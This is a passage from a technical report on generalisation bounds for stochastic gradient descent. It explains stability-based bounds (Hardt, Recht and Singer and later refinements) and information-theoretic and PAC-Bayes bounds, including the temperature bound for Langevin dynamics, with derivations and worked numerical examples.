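Algorithmic stability measures how much a model depends on its training set, without the coupling terms of the path-based bounds. One replaces a single training example, trains again with the same random choices, and compares the two models. If no single example changes the model much, the model cannot fit its training examples much better than new ones. The step size $\eta$ affects every update in both runs, so stability analysis is a natural way to derive a bound that depends explicitly on $\eta$.

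### Why a stable algorithm generalises

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted a 2002 definition by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff to randomised algorithms such as SGD. Let $A(S)$ be the weights that an algorithm returns on the training set $S$. The algorithm is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big]\le\epsilon$$

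for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation covers only the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the batches.

The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most $\epsilon$. To prove this, draw $n$ training examples $z_i$ and $n$ spare examples $z_i'$ from the same distribution, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. The loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$ and the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ have the same expectation, because each is the loss of a trained model on one of its own training examples. The spare example $z_i'$ played no part in training $A(S)$, so the expected loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i'$ is the expected population risk. Therefore

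$$\mathbb E[F-\hat F]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big]\le\epsilon,$$

since each term compares two training sets that differ in one example. This controls the gap on average over training sets, whereas most of the earlier bounds hold with high probability for the particular set at hand.

### Two runs side by side

Suppose the loss on every example is convex, with Lipschitz constant $L$ and smoothness constant $G$. SGD runs on $S$ and $S'$ from the same starting point with the same sequence of batches, and $\delta_k$ is the distance between the two weight vectors after $k$ steps.

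If a batch does not contain the changed example, both runs apply the same update function to their weights. This multiplies the difference between the two weight vectors by $I-\eta\bar H$, where $\bar H$ is the batch Hessian averaged along the line between them. The eigenvalues of $\bar H$ lie between 0 and $G$, so if $\eta\le2/G$, those of $I-\eta\bar H$ lie between −1 and 1 and the distance between the weight vectors cannot grow.

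If the batch does contain the changed example, the step is an average of $b$ single-example steps. The $b-1$ steps on shared examples do not increase the distance. The remaining one moves each run by at most $\eta L$, which adds at most $2\eta L$ to the distance before averaging and $2\eta L/b$ after it. A random batch contains the changed example with probability $b/n$, so

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{k+1}\le\mathbb E\,\delta_k+\frac bn\cdot\frac{2\eta L}{b}=\mathbb E\,\delta_k+\frac{2\eta L}{n}.$$

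The distance starts at zero. Adding up the steps, and multiplying by $L$ to convert a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives the result of Hardt and colleagues:

$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^T\eta_k.$$

The batch size cancels because a larger batch contains the changed example more often but reduces its effect on each step by the same factor. It reappears in the bound if we count passes over the data (epochs) instead of steps. Each epoch has $n/b$ steps, so after $m$ epochs at a constant step size the bound is $2L^2\eta m/b$. This doesn't depend on $n$, so for a fixed number of epochs, more data does not lower the bound unless the batch size grows or the step size shrinks.

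In the example problem without weight decay, with $n=10{,}000$, $b=100$, $\eta=0.5$ and $L=1$, the bound is 0.01 after one epoch and 1.0 after 100 epochs. For the settings that gave a difference of 12.7 in the convex example at the start of the report, the bound is 0.004. The earlier bound is larger almost entirely because it does not assume smoothness.

The conditions on convexity and step size hold here, since $G=1$ without the penalty and $\eta$ may be as large as 2. The condition on $L$ does not hold, because the weights are unbounded without weight decay. One fix is to use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond, so that $L=1$ holds exactly. Another is to project the weights back onto a ball after every step, which never increases the distance between two runs. A ball of radius 10 gives $L=11$, which raises the bound after one epoch from 0.01 to 1.21.

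### With weight decay, the step size cancels

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds at least $\lambda$ to every curvature. If $\eta\le1/G$, each step now shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of at least $1-\eta\lambda$, and

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,\mathbb E\,\delta_k+\frac{2\eta L}{n}.$$

A larger step adds more distance each time, but it also removes a larger share of the existing distance. The two effects balance at a distance of $2L/(\lambda n)$, so the bound becomes

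$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$$

for any number of steps. Here $G$ and $L$ refer to the loss with its penalty. In the example problem, the condition $\eta\le1/G$ again allows step sizes up to 0.91. With $L=1$ the bound is 0.002. For the same settings, the fractal bound of Camuto and colleagues was 3.5 times the range of the loss.

The fractal bound fell as $\eta$ rose, but this one is 0.002 at every permitted step size. The step size affects only how quickly the distance approaches its limit. After $T$ steps, the bound is 0.002 multiplied by $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. After one epoch, this factor is 0.99 at $\eta=0.5$ and 0.63 at $\eta=0.1$.

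The value of 0.002 assumes the convention $L=1$. The weights stay within a radius of 10, where the worst-case $L$ is 12, which gives a bound of 0.29. Hardt and colleagues use a smaller ball. The zero vector has a loss of at most 0.5 here, and the best weights cannot have a higher penalised loss, so their length is at most $\sqrt{1/\lambda}=3.2$. Projecting onto a ball of that radius lowers $L$ to 4.5 and the bound to 0.040, which is still informative because it is far below 0.5. Because $L$ also depends on $\lambda$, halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 raises the bound to 0.13.

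### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a step can push the two runs apart even when both use the same batch. The Hessian may have eigenvalues as low as $-G$, so each step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to $1+\eta G$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $G=1.1$, ten steps can increase the distance 80-fold.

Hardt and colleagues control this growth by shrinking the steps. With batches of one example and $\eta_k\le c/k$, the growth factors from step $t_0$ to step $T$ multiply to about $(T/t_0)^{Gc}$, which is a power of $T$ instead of an exponential. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the changed example first appears, which happens by step $t_0$ with probability at most $t_0/n$. For a loss between 0 and 1 this gives

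$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{G(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{Gc},$$

and the best choice of $t_0$ leads to

$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{1+1/(Gc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac1{Gc+1}}\,T^{\frac{Gc}{Gc+1}}.$$

The exponent of $T$ is the same as in the formula for random set stability, which Tuci and colleagues use for whole paths.

With $L=1$, $G=1.1$, $c=0.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.007 after 10,000 steps and 0.038 after a million. However, the million step sizes add up to only 7.2, the same as about 14 steps at $\eta=0.5$, and a small bound on the generalisation gap is of little use if the steps are too small to reduce the training loss. Weight decay improves the bound by replacing $G$ with $G-\lambda$, but this makes little difference for a network whose curvature is in the hundreds or thousands.

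None of these bounds depends on the particular training data, because of how uniform stability is defined. The definition requires the inequality to hold for every pair of training sets and every new example, however improbable, so $L$ and $G$ are maxima over all possible examples. The bounds therefore give the same value for true and random labels, and fail the random-label test as the capacity bounds did.

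### Are the worst cases real?

The constants might be loose, in which case a better proof would help. In *Stability of SGD* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the random-label experiments, showed that for convex losses this is mostly not so. They used a quadratic loss and two training sets whose differing examples $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal to all the other inputs. Let $\xi$ be the curvature of the loss along $x-x'$. The expected distance between the runs then follows an exact rule:

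$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_k\xi)\,\mathbb E\,\delta_k+\frac{\eta_k}{n}\|x-x'\|.$$

If $\xi$ is zero, nothing pulls the runs together and the distance grows with the sum of the step sizes. This loss can be trimmed so that it is convex, smooth and $L$-Lipschitz, and its stability parameter is then at least $\frac{L}{2n}\sum_k\eta_k$. With $L=1$ this is a quarter of the upper bound, so for the 100 epochs in the example problem, where the upper bound is 1.0, no proof that uses only these assumptions can give a stability bound below 0.25. The team also proved that $1/(\lambda n)$ is the right rate for strongly convex losses.

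If $\xi$ is negative, the distance grows exponentially at a constant step size, so a bound for general non-convex losses with constant steps must be exponential in $T$. For shrinking steps $\eta_k=a/(Gk)$, however, Zhang and colleagues improved Hardt and colleagues' rate from $T^{a/(1+a)}/n$ to $T^a/n^{1+a}$ and proved a matching lower bound. With $a=0.55$, $n=10{,}000$ and a million steps, the new rate is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

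These lower bounds apply to the stability parameter, not the generalisation gap. They show that some pair of training sets makes the two runs diverge, but such pairs may be very rare in practice. Any large improvement has to come from properties of the data. For linear models whose data satisfy a condition on their second moments, the same team proved a bound that does not grow with $T$, even when $\lambda$ is as small as order $1/n^4$. For $n=10{,}000$, this $\lambda$ is about $10^{-16}$, and $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ would be $2\times10^{12}L^2$.

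### Bringing the data back

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, took the average over training sets and new examples drawn from the actual distribution, instead of the worst case. The proof that stability limits the gap still works, because it only ever used averages. For convex losses and step sizes $c/\sqrt k$, their bound is of the order of

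$$\sqrt{c\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n}+c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{n},$$

where $F(w_0)$ is the population risk at the starting point, $F^*$ is the lowest possible risk, and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradients. SGD is therefore more stable if it starts from a good model and the gradients are not too noisy. For non-convex losses with steps $c/k$, the expected curvature at the starting point, plus a correction, takes the place of $G$ in the exponent. This suggests comparing several pre-trained models before training and starting from the one with the lowest risk and the flattest surroundings. The bounds cover only a single pass over the data.

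They tested the non-convex bound on a small convolutional network with about 18,000 weights, trained on the MNIST digits, and found it roughly ten times smaller than the bound of Hardt and colleagues. Both bounds used the largest values observed during training, $L\approx79$ and $G\approx1{,}692$, with $c=0.001$. For one pass over 60,000 examples, the formula of Hardt and colleagues then gives 0.068, but the step sizes add up to only 0.012. The value of $c$ also exceeds the data-dependent theorem's limit of $1/G$, about 0.0006 here, and the theorem has a second, stricter limit. The comparison therefore shows how the two formulas behave but does not establish either number as a valid bound.

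Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the Lipschitz constant altogether. They point out that $L$ can be prohibitively large for deep networks. Their replacement uses the fact that a gradient step of size $1/G$ lowers a smooth loss by at least $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2G)$. A loss that is never negative cannot fall by more than its current value, so $\|\nabla\ell\|\le\sqrt{2G\ell}$. The steepness is therefore limited by the loss itself, and the average distance between the runs is at most

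$$\frac{2\sqrt{2G}}{n}\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\mathbb E\sqrt{\hat F(w_k)}.$$

In the example problem without weight decay, $G=1$ and the training loss starts at no more than 0.5, so $\sqrt{2G\hat F}$ is at most 1. The convention $L=1$ is therefore correct at the start of training. If the training loss falls to 0.005, each further step adds only a tenth as much distance. Models that fit well early are more stable, but the worst-case formula does not account for this.

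Lei and Ying use the distance between the runs to bound the gap, with another inequality that does not need $L$. If $\epsilon^2$ is the average squared distance, the expected gap is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2G\hat F}+G\epsilon^2/2$, so a small training loss tightens the bound a second time. If some model has zero population risk, a constant step size and about $n$ steps bring the population risk down to order $1/n$, whereas the best available rate with the worst-case $L$ is $1/\sqrt n$. However, the stability bound contains the training losses along the path. Lei and Ying bound these beforehand with results from optimisation theory, but one can also measure them after training.

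For classification with a margin, the data enter in a simpler form. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, studied linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, where some unit vector separates the two classes with margin $\gamma$. The gradient of the logistic loss is no longer than the loss itself, which is a stronger property than the square-root inequality when the loss is small. On separable data the training loss falls roughly as $1/k$, so the distance between the runs grows only logarithmically. For gradient descent and SGD with a constant step size, the expected loss on new data is at most a constant times

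$$\frac{\log^2T}{\gamma^2T}+\frac{\log^2T}{\gamma^2n}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, this expression is 0.068 after 10,000 steps and 0.077 after a million, while the general convex bound grows a hundredfold over the same range. The margin now appears explicitly, but the step size is now part of the unstated constant.

The bound also depends on how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. If the loss falls as a power of the margin, $x^{-\alpha}$, the bound is lowest at about $T=n$ and then gets worse, so stopping early helps. At $\alpha=1$ and $T=n$, the bound is of order $n^{-1/3}$, while the usual margin argument for the classifier that gradient descent eventually approaches gives no useful bound. A loss that falls faster than exponentially does not improve the bound, because its gradients are larger relative to its value and the runs separate faster.

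### What a second pass can do

The convex bound relies on smoothness, and without it a single step can push two nearby runs far apart. For the loss $|w|$ and a step size of 0.5, weights at 0.01 and −0.01 move to −0.49 and 0.49. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.98 even though both runs used the same example. In the non-smooth case the stability bound gains an extra term of order $\eta\sqrt T$, which does not shrink with $n$.

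Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that this term has real consequences for the population risk. For convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded region, a single pass with $b=1$ and $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ brings the risk within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

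$$\eta\sqrt T+\frac1{\eta T}.$$

With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ and $T=2n$, the first term is $\sqrt2$, so a second pass can undo everything the first achieved. For a smooth loss with $L=1$ and the same settings, Hardt and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by $4/\sqrt n$, or 0.04 with 10,000 examples.

In this construction, each example is a random half of a collection of more than $2^n$ vectors. Each vector is missing from all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so there is a good chance that at least one is missing from all of them. Moving the weights towards this missing vector does not raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on about half of all new examples. During the first pass the weights barely move, but their small changes encode which examples have appeared. From the second pass onwards, the gradients can depend on this information and move the weights towards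 the missing vector. This cannot happen in the first pass, because each gradient is computed on an example that has not yet affected the weights.

The loss function is artificial, and the problem needs more than 500 weights per training example. The constant is also tiny. In the part of the proof that covers 34 or more passes, the guaranteed excess risk is only about $\min(\eta\sqrt T,1)/24{,}000$. The theorem shows that the excess risk need not shrink as $n$ grows, but not that a second pass does serious harm in practice. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how the population risk of multi-pass SGD behaves on smooth losses.

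They also found that after one pass with the best step size, the population risk is close to optimal, yet the empirical risk can remain far above its minimum and the gap can be of order 1. Stability bounds therefore cannot explain why one-pass SGD works. It works because each example is new when SGD uses it, and this argument fails as soon as the second pass begins.

### Bounds that do not grow with training time

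Without weight decay, the convex bound grows with every step, but test performance often does not worsen steadily. *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2023) compares the distributions of the weights in two runs whose training sets differ in one example. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the influence of SGD's starting point fades at a steady rate, the small difference that one example makes at each step cannot accumulate without limit.

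For least squares without weight decay, the rate of forgetting depends on the batches. Let $A$ be the average of $a_ia_i^\top$ over a batch and $\mu_b$ the expected value of its smallest eigenvalue. For $\eta\le1/R^2$, a step shrinks distances by a factor of $1-\eta\mu_b$ on average. If training starts from zero, the bound of Zhu and colleagues becomes, after many steps,

$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{2LD^2}{\mu_b\,n}\Big(1+\frac{q}{\mu_b}\Big),$$

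where $D$ limits the length of $(a_i,y_i)$, $q$ is the expected length of the batch average of $a_iy_i$, and $\mu_b$ is the smaller value for the two training sets. The step size has cancelled once more, for the same reason as with weight decay. But the batch size and the data are still there, through $\mu_b$. Larger batches raise the expected smallest eigenvalue and lower the bound. A batch with fewer examples than the model has weights leaves some directions flat, so $\mu_b=0$ and there is no bound at all.

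Weight decay makes $\mu_b$ at least $\lambda$. In the example problem, with $D^2=2$, $q\le1$ and $L=1$, the result is 0.044. $L$ belongs to a second loss used only for evaluation, because a loss cannot be both strongly convex and Lipschitz over the whole space. Zhu and colleagues consider this need for a surrogate loss the main limitation of their approach.

They extended the method to non-convex losses that behave like strongly convex ones at long range:

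$$\big\langle\nabla\ell(w,z)-\nabla\ell(v,z),\,w-v\big\rangle\ge\mu\|w-v\|^2-K.$$

The constant $K$ measures how non-convex the loss may be, and $K=0$ is the strongly convex case. The bound again stops growing with time, but as $n$ increases it tends to $L\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, which is 0.45 for $L=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and $K=0.01$. The limit is positive when $K>0$ because the two runs may settle in different valleys of the loss, and the assumptions don't guarantee that they come back together. Adding random noise to each step lets either run reach any region, so the bound then falls as $1/n$.

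### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

Ordinary SGD on a neural network has no such noise, and most stability results for it require steps of order $1/k$. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this to order $1/\sqrt k$ for a class of homogeneous networks. A network is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. A ReLU network with three ordinary layers has $H=3$, and adding layers with normalised weights before them does not change $H$.

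In a two-class problem, rescaling the weights of such a network does not change the sign of its output, so only their direction matters for classification. For a loss with the same scaling property, a step of size $\eta$ at weights $w$ moves the direction like a step of size

$$\tilde\eta=\eta\,\|w\|^{H-2}.$$

The proof assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the lowest possible population loss. SGD then keeps shrinking the weights, roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. When $H=3$, steps of order $1/\sqrt k$ therefore change the direction of the weights as steps of order $1/k$ would, and Hardt and colleagues' argument applies to the direction. In experiments with a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, steps of order $1/\sqrt k$ trained faster and gave better test accuracy than steps of order $1/k$.

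For a loss that is smooth in the direction, the bound is

$$\text{expected gap}\le(Lm_2)^{\frac1{m_1+1}}\Big(1+\frac1{m_1}\Big)\frac{T^{m_1/(m_1+1)}}{n},$$

$$m_1=\frac{4c_2}{s}\Big(B+\frac GH\Big),\qquad m_2=\frac{8c_2L}{Hs},$$

where $B$ is the largest loss and $s$ the lowest possible population loss, both for weights of length 1. The step size appears only through $c_2$, a constant of at least 1.

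Ma and colleagues give an example loss with $H=3$, $s=1$, $B=2.83$, $L=8.49$ and $G=16.97$. Taking $c_2=1$ gives $m_1=33.9$, so the bound grows almost in proportion to $T$. For $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.92 after one pass and 1.80 after two, while the loss varies only between 1 and 2.83, a range of 1.83. The bound vanishes as $n$ grows if $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1+1/m_1}$, which allows more than one pass. With these constants the exponent is 1.03, and $n^{1.03}$ is only about 1.3 passes over 10,000 examples.

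## Noisy training: information bounds and the temperature bound

Stability analysis compares two runs point by point, and for non-convex losses the two can drift far apart unless the steps shrink quickly. If random noise is added to every step, each training set leads to a distribution of final weights, and two such distributions can overlap heavily even if individual runs end in different places. Information-theoretic bounds measure that overlap. For one idealised kind of noisy training, they give a formula containing only the noise level, the loss before training, the number of examples and the failure probability.

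### Measuring what the weights reveal about the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are the same and infinite if $Q$ can produce weights that $P$ cannot. The mutual information $I(W;S)$ between the trained weights $W$ and the training set $S$ is an average of such divergences over training sets. Each divergence compares the distribution of weights after training on one set with the distribution of weights over all possible training sets. The mutual information is zero if the weights don't depend on the training set.

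In 2017 Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb E[F(W)-\hat F(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses the inequality $\mathbb E_Qf\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_Pe^f$, which holds for any function $f$ and distributions $Q$ and $P$. Let $Q$ be the joint distribution of weights and data, and let $P$ have the same marginals but draw the weights independently of the data, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=I$. Let $f$ be $t$ times the gap. Under $P$ the gap is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, and $\log\mathbb E_Pe^f$ is at most $t^2/(8n)$. The expected gap is therefore at most $I/t+t/(8n)$, and setting $t=\sqrt{8nI}$ gives the result. If an algorithm picks one of $K$ models, $I$ is at most $\log K$, and the formula reduces to the union bound for $K$ models without its $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

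PAC-Bayes bounds are close relatives. One fixes a distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, every distribution $Q$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[F(w)-\hat F(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound covers the training set at hand and averages only over the randomness of the weights. The choice of prior links the two bounds. If the prior $P$ is the distribution of trained weights over all possible training sets, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ over those sets is $I(W;S)$, the smallest average any prior can give.

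Both results keep the algorithm and the data, which capacity bounds discard, but in a form that nobody can evaluate. Mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution, and computing it would require the full distribution of trained weights for every possible training set. In PAC-Bayes bounds the data are known and the prior is a free choice, but there is generally no formula for the distribution of weights that training produces. Researchers often replace it with a distribution they choose, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which gives an after-training bound.

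The inequality itself can be fairly tight. In the earlier example of 10,000 coin-flip labels that can be read from the weights, $I$ is at least 6,931 and the bound is at least 0.59, while the true gap of a model that memorises them is 0.5.

### What one noisy step can reveal

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with Gaussian noise added to each step:

$$w_k=w_{k-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k}\nabla\ell(w_{k-1},z_i)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

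where every coordinate of $\varepsilon_k$ has variance 1. The constant $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a small $\beta$ means strong noise. Langevin dynamics is the version in which each batch is the whole training set. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, the noise moves each weight by about 0.0014 per step. In a model with a million weights, the whole noise vector has a length of about 1.4, while a gradient step with $L=1$ has a length of at most 0.001. The noise points in a new random direction each time and partly cancels over many steps, whereas the gradient steps can add up.

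In 2018 Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh showed how this noise limits the mutual information. The final weights cannot reveal more about the data than the whole path does, and the information in the path is a sum with one term per step. Given the current weights, the next weights are Gaussian, and only the centre of the Gaussian depends on the data. Two Gaussians with variance $s^2$ in every direction and centres a distance $m$ apart have a divergence of $m^2/(2s^2)$. Here $s^2=2\eta/\beta$. If the prior for the step is a Gaussian centred on the current weights, then $m$ is at most $\eta L$, and the step reveals at most $\beta\eta L^2/4$. Adding up the steps gives

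$$\text{expected gap}\le L\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k\beta_k\eta_k}{8n}}.$$

With $L=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and the values of $\eta$ and $\beta$ above, this is 0.11 after 1,000 steps and exceeds 1 after 80,000.

A better prior helps a great deal. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, held out one training example and let the prior for each step use the gradients of the other $n-1$. In Langevin dynamics the full gradient is an average over all $n$ examples, so this forecast misses only by about $1/n$ of one example's gradient. The divergence at each step therefore falls by a factor of order $n^2$. The price is that the bound now averages over one held-out example instead of $n$, which removes the $n$ from the denominator inside the square root. For a classifier's error rate, the net result is

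$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{L}{2(n-1)}\sqrt{\sum_k\beta_k\eta_k}.$$

(Using the Gaussian formula throughout the proof gives a constant smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) For the same settings as before, the bound is 0.0016 after 1,000 steps and 0.05 after a million. Anyone can compute it before training. It doesn't require convexity, smoothness or a limit on the step size. But it grows with the square root of the training time $\eta T$, and it depends on $\eta$ and $T$ only through that product.

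The batch size cancelled in the stability bound, which adds up distances. It remains here because the information bound adds up squared distances, which gives a factor of $(b/n)(1/b^2)=1/(bn)$. The SGLD bound is therefore of order $\sqrt{\beta\eta T/(bn)}$, and for the same number of steps it is ten times larger with batches of 100 than with full batches of 10,000.

Negrea and colleagues' main bounds replace the worst-case $L$ with the disagreement between the gradients of different examples, measured during the run. In their experiments, the squared disagreement was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms used in an earlier bound, and the resulting bounds stayed below the trivial value for many more epochs. These bounds depend on the data, but they can be computed only after training. They are smallest when $\eta$ and $\beta$ are small, but Negrea and colleagues warn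 that it is hard to reach a low training error at those settings.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

For plain SGD, which adds no noise, the mutual information can be infinite. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoided this by adding noise only in the analysis. Alongside the real path $w_k$ they define a virtual path that takes the same steps, with gradients computed at the real weights, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The final virtual weights are the real ones plus the accumulated noise. The virtual weights have finite mutual information with the data, so the information bound applies to them. A bound for the real weights must also account for how much the loss changes between the virtual and the real weights.

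For a loss between 0 and 1 the result is

$$|\text{expected gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^T\frac{\eta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}\,\mathbb E[V_k+\Gamma_k]}+|\Delta|.$$

$V_k$ is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient at step $k$. $\Gamma_k$ is the squared change in the population gradient from adding the noise accumulated so far to the weights. $\Delta$ compares how much the final noise changes the loss on new data with how much it changes the loss on the training data. It is small if the final weights lie in a flat region. Larger virtual noise shrinks the factor $1/\sigma_k^2$ but raises $\Delta$. The inequality holds for every noise sequence fixed in advance, so the noise needs no tuning, unlike in SGLD.

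Although the step size appears in the formula, we can only evaluate the bound after training. $V_k$, $\Gamma_k$ and $\Delta$ depend on the weights that SGD reaches, and no formula predicts those weights from $\eta$ and $b$. Two of the terms also contain the population gradient, which we can only estimate from extra data.

Worst-case constants make the bound explicit but loose. If the curvature is at most $G$ in every direction and the model has $p$ weights, $\Gamma_k$ is at most about $G^2p\,k\,\sigma^2$ for constant noise, and $\sigma$ cancels from that part of the sum. For one pass over 10,000 examples with $b=100$, $\eta=0.01$, $G=1$ and a million weights, the $\Gamma$ part alone comes to about 7. Neu and colleagues still obtain bounds that vanish as $n$ grows, provided the number of weights is fixed. For a single pass, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$ with small batches and $\eta$ of order $1/n$,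 and $n^{-1/2}$ with batches of order $\sqrt n$ and $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. Their formula gives smaller bounds for larger batches, though they acknowledge that larger batches often generalise worse in practice.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* tested this conflict using a tightened version of the virtual-noise bound from 2022. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the batch size shrank the true generalisation gap but raised the bound. The term that sums over the training path caused the mismatch, while the flatness term followed the gap to some extent.

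To fix this, the paper lets the virtual path depend on everything in the run, including the training data. The proof can then move the final weights towards the average result of many independent runs, mainly along flat directions, where the move barely changes the loss. Only the variation between runs along sharp directions remains. The new bound followed the generalisation gap as the batch size and learning rate changed, and was only a few per cent above it.

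Evaluating the bound takes a lot of computation. Each setting required six models trained on different splits of the data, plus gradients and Hessians of the population loss estimated on validation data. Most of the bound's value came from a term that relies on the population gradient, while the information terms were close to zero. The paper names this reliance as its main limitation.

The virtual path also accumulates noise, so the flatness penalty grows with every step. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, instead add a single noise vector to the current weights at each step and do not carry it forward, so the penalty stays about the same size throughout training. For bounded losses, they report a path term of order $1/n$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is of order $\sigma^2$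 and the path term is of order $1/(\sigma n)$. Balancing the two gives their overall rate of $n^{-2/3}$.

On a linear loss, full-batch gradient descent adds the same data-dependent vector to the weights at every step. After $T$ steps the weights contain $T$ times that vector, masked by only one noise vector. If a single step reveals 0.00005 units of information per weight, then 100 steps reveal 0.35, but summing the information from each step gives only 0.005. It is unclear how a bound that adds up separate steps, as Xiong and colleagues' does, can cover this case without the accumulated noise.

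### The second law of thermodynamics

All these bounds add up the information each step reveals about the training data, so they grow with training time unless the steps shrink. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids this sum by comparing the distribution of the weights at any time with their initial distribution.

They study Langevin dynamics in the limit of infinitely small steps:

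$$dw=-\nabla\hat F(w)\,dt-\lambda w\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion and $\hat F$ is the training loss without the weight-decay penalty. Training starts from random Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$. Call this starting distribution $\nu$. The process has a stationary distribution $\pi$, known in physics as a Gibbs distribution:

$$\pi(w)=\frac1Z\,\nu(w)\,e^{-\beta\hat F(w)}.$$

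$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but it will cancel.

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the weights at time $t$. The argument then takes three steps.

1. The divergence from the stationary distribution never increases, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|\pi)\le\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi)$. Applying the same random update to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, and the update leaves $\pi$ unchanged. Thomas Cover described this as a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. The familiar law, that entropy does not fall, is the case in which $\pi$ is uniform.
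2. The formula for $\pi$ gives, for any distribution $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(p\|\nu)+\beta\,\mathbb E_p\hat F+\log Z$.
3. Substituting this on both sides cancels $\log Z$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu)=0$, what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\nu)\le\beta\big(\mathbb E\hat F(w_0)-\mathbb E\hat F(w_t)\big)\le\beta\,\mathbb E\hat F(w_0).$$

Training can therefore move the distribution of the weights away from its starting point by at most $\beta$ times the fall in training loss. This holds even if the process never gets close to its stationary distribution.

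The starting distribution does not depend on the data, so it can serve as the PAC-Bayes prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, at any time $t$,

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb E\hat F(w_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The expectation is over the starting weights and the noise. The gap can be measured with any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, even if training used a different loss. The same formula holds for weights confined to a box if the starting weights are drawn uniformly from the box and training reflects the weights at its walls.

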